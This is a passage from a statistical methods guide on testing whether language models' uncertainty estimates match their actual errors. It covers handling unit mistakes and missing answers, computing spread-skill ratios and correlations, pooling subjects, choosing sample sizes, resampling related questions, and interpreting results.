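Technical failures can have the same effect. In the molecular study, Gemini 3.8 Flash at high reasoning effort ran out of space in 15% to 35% of its calls on the clean datasets, and the molecules it finished were mostly ones that were easy for it. A content filter stopped Claude Opus 5.5 from returning any answer when the prompt contained 250 or more example molecules. The tester should report the share of missing answers and compare models only on questions that all of them answered.

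Unit mistakes can dominate the squared error. Suppose a model's log errors on 150 questions have a standard deviation of 0.3, and its stated spread is always 0.3. If one answer is off by a factor of 1,000 because the model gave it in thousands, that log error of 6.9 raises the root-mean-square error to 0.64 and lowers the ratio of spread to error from 1 to 0.47.

With five repeated answers, the same mistake can instead raise the ratio of an otherwise reliable model to 1.24. This happens if the mistake occurs in only one answer to one question, because it then adds more to the spread than to the error of the mean.

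The main results should normally include such mistakes, because users would face them too. For illustration, Bosse and colleagues removed fewer than 0.2% of each model's forecasts because these had an excessive influence on the averages, but they say a regular evaluation should usually keep such forecasts. Repeating the calculation without the extreme misses shows how much the results depend on them.

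For stated spreads, the median of the absolute error divided by the spread is a useful check, since a few extreme values hardly affect it. It should be about 0.67 if the errors are normal. A median near 0.67 with a very low spread-skill ratio suggests that a few large misses are causing the low ratio.

Any correction of units has to work without the true values. When Busch and colleagues asked for solubilities from memory, some replies gave moles per litre instead of its logarithm. The rank correlation between Sonnet 5.5's answers and the true values was 0.27 without conversion and 0.94 with it. Their rule converted positive answers for molecules whose true value was negative. That is reasonable when screening for memorized values, but in a test of errors it would use the true values to correct the model's answers. It would be better to have the model write the unit next to each number.

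*OpenEstimate* excluded Llama 3.1 8B from most of its analysis because the model misread units, so those results describe only models that can handle the format.

### Calculating the results

The tester should make the following calculations separately for each kind of report.

1. **Spread-skill ratio.** If some repeated answers are missing, the correction for ensemble size has to use the number of valid answers to each question, $n_k$:

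$$\text{SSR} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_k \frac{n_k+1}{n_k}\,S_k^2}{\sum_k (\bar{x}_k-y_k)^2}}.$$

2. **Binned errors.** The binned test should have at least three bins.
3. **Correlation and ceiling.** The correlation between spread and absolute error belongs next to the value simulated with random stand-in truths, with ties preserved.
4. **Histogram.** The tester counts ranks for repeated answers and PIT values for stated distributions.
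5. **Simple predictors.** The rivals to the spread should include the size of the estimate and the typical error in each subject.

To compare the predictors fairly, the tester can split the questions into two halves. In the first half, the tester sorts the questions into bins by one predictor and records the root-mean-square error in each bin. The tester then uses these errors as the spreads for the matching bins in the second half and calculates the average CRPS there. The model's own spread goes through the same procedure, so it doesn't score worse merely because it is too large or too small. If the model's spread scores no better than the size of the estimate, it adds nothing useful to that predictor.

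### Pooling different subjects

A model may give wider spreads for harder subjects without giving wider spreads for the harder questions within a subject. Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions about museum attendance and start-up funding, and half the questions in each subject are easy and half are hard. The log errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for easy museum questions and 0.3 for hard ones, and 0.5 for easy start-up questions and 1.5 for hard ones.

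One model gives a spread of about 0.22 for every museum and 1.12 for every start-up, with tiny random differences. These values are the root-mean-square errors for the two subjects. Another model gives the correct spread for every question.

| Correlation of spread with size of error | Museums | Start-ups | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that knows only the subject | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Model that knows each question's difficulty | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

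Both models have a spread-skill ratio of 1, overall and in each subject. The first model's overall correlation of 0.49 would help someone dividing checking time between museums and start-ups, but not someone who asks only about museums.

The tester should therefore calculate the correlation within each subject and average the results. In the binned test, each bin can take the same share of every subject. For example, one bin can hold the third of museums and the third of start-ups with the smallest spreads.

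### How many questions and repeats

The more times the tester repeats each question, the more precisely they can measure its spread. The values in the second column below are for normally distributed answers with a constant true spread. The last column gives the highest correlation a reliable model could reach if the true spread were 1 on half the questions and 3 on the other half.

| Repeats per question | Typical variation in measured spread, relative to its mean | Highest correlation with size of error |
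|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 36% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 24% | 0.45 |
| 20 | 16% | 0.48 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.50 |

The gain beyond 20 repeats is small.

The number of questions determines the precision of the other results. The table gives standard errors, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction.

| Independent questions | Root-mean-square error, relative | Rank correlation | Coverage of 80% ranges |
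|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 0.14 | 5.7 points |
| 150 | 6% | 0.08 | 3.3 points |
| 500 | 3% | 0.04 | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.03 | 1.3 points |

The second column assumes normal errors. If the errors follow a *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom, which produces more extreme values, a bin of 50 questions gives the root-mean-square error only to about 20%. The third column applies to correlations near zero. A tester needs roughly 300 to 400 questions to distinguish a rank correlation of 0.4 from a ceiling of 0.5.

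A reasonable test might have 150 questions in each of three subjects, which allows three bins of 50 per subject. Asking for ten answers and one range per question takes 4,950 requests. Ten answers give 11 possible ranks, so a histogram with 20 expected cases at each rank needs 220 questions. A single subject has only 150, so the tester would have to merge neighbouring ranks in its histogram.

New questions usually improve an estimate of average accuracy more than repeats do. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. For the median model, unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval around its score by only 14%. A test of repeat spread still needs repeats because it measures the variation between them.

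### Resampling groups of related questions

The sample sizes above assume independent questions. If 150 questions come in 30 groups of five, and the squared errors within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 150 divided by $1 + 4 \times 0.5$, or 50. Miller found that allowing for groups increased the standard error by 10% on one reading test and tripled it on another.

Repeated answers to the same question are also related. Zhou and colleagues found that treating every run as independent made intervals for conclusions about new problems roughly half as wide as they should be.

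To allow for this, the tester can resample whole groups, such as all the questions about one museum or from one source. If there are 30 groups, the tester draws 30 at random with replacement, keeps every question and answer in them, and recalculates the ratio, the bins and the correlation. After 2,000 rounds, the tester takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. When comparing two models, the tester should use the same draws for both. With only a few groups, the interval is unreliable.

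The five answers to a question should stay together when resampling. Drawing five of them with replacement would produce duplicates and lower the average variance by 20%, making the model appear under-dispersed. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates intervals for average scores that account for repeated answers.

Forecast errors can be correlated even when the forecasts cover different subjects. If a model had forecast the 2020 attendance of 150 museums in January 2020, the pandemic would have made nearly all its estimates far too high, and the 150 forecasts would amount to a single observation. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with its own forecast date.

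### Reading the results

| Result | What it indicates | Rule out first |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio well below 1 | Spread too small | A few unit mistakes, biases that differ between subjects, errors in the answer key |
| Ratio well above 1 | Spread too large | Memorized or leaked answers, a unit mistake in one of the repeats |
| Ratio near 1, same error in every bin | Spread the right size on average but uninformative | Too few repeats, questions of nearly equal difficulty |
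| Error rises with spread, but the ratio is far from 1 | Right order, wrong size | Differences between subjects |
| Correlation overall but not within subjects | The model knows only which subjects are hard | Too few questions in each subject |
| Low correlation, close to its ceiling | Spread about as informative as the questions allow | Stated spreads that vary too little, which also lower the simulated ceiling |
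| Correlation above its ceiling | Stated spreads vary too little | Sampling error, a shared divisor in spread and error |
| Spread no better than the size of the estimate | The model reports roughly a fixed percentage | Errors left in their original units |
| U-shaped histogram | Spread too small | Opposite biases in different subjects, errors in the answer key |
| Sloping histogram | Estimates too high or too low | Questions selected by their outcome, a fixed rule for ties |
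| Flat histogram and ratio near 1, but slopes in opposite directions for high and low estimates | Estimates too extreme or too cautious | Sorting by the mean of only a few answers |
| Repeat spread much smaller than the stated spread | Errors shared by all the answers | A low temperature, stored replies returned instead of new ones |
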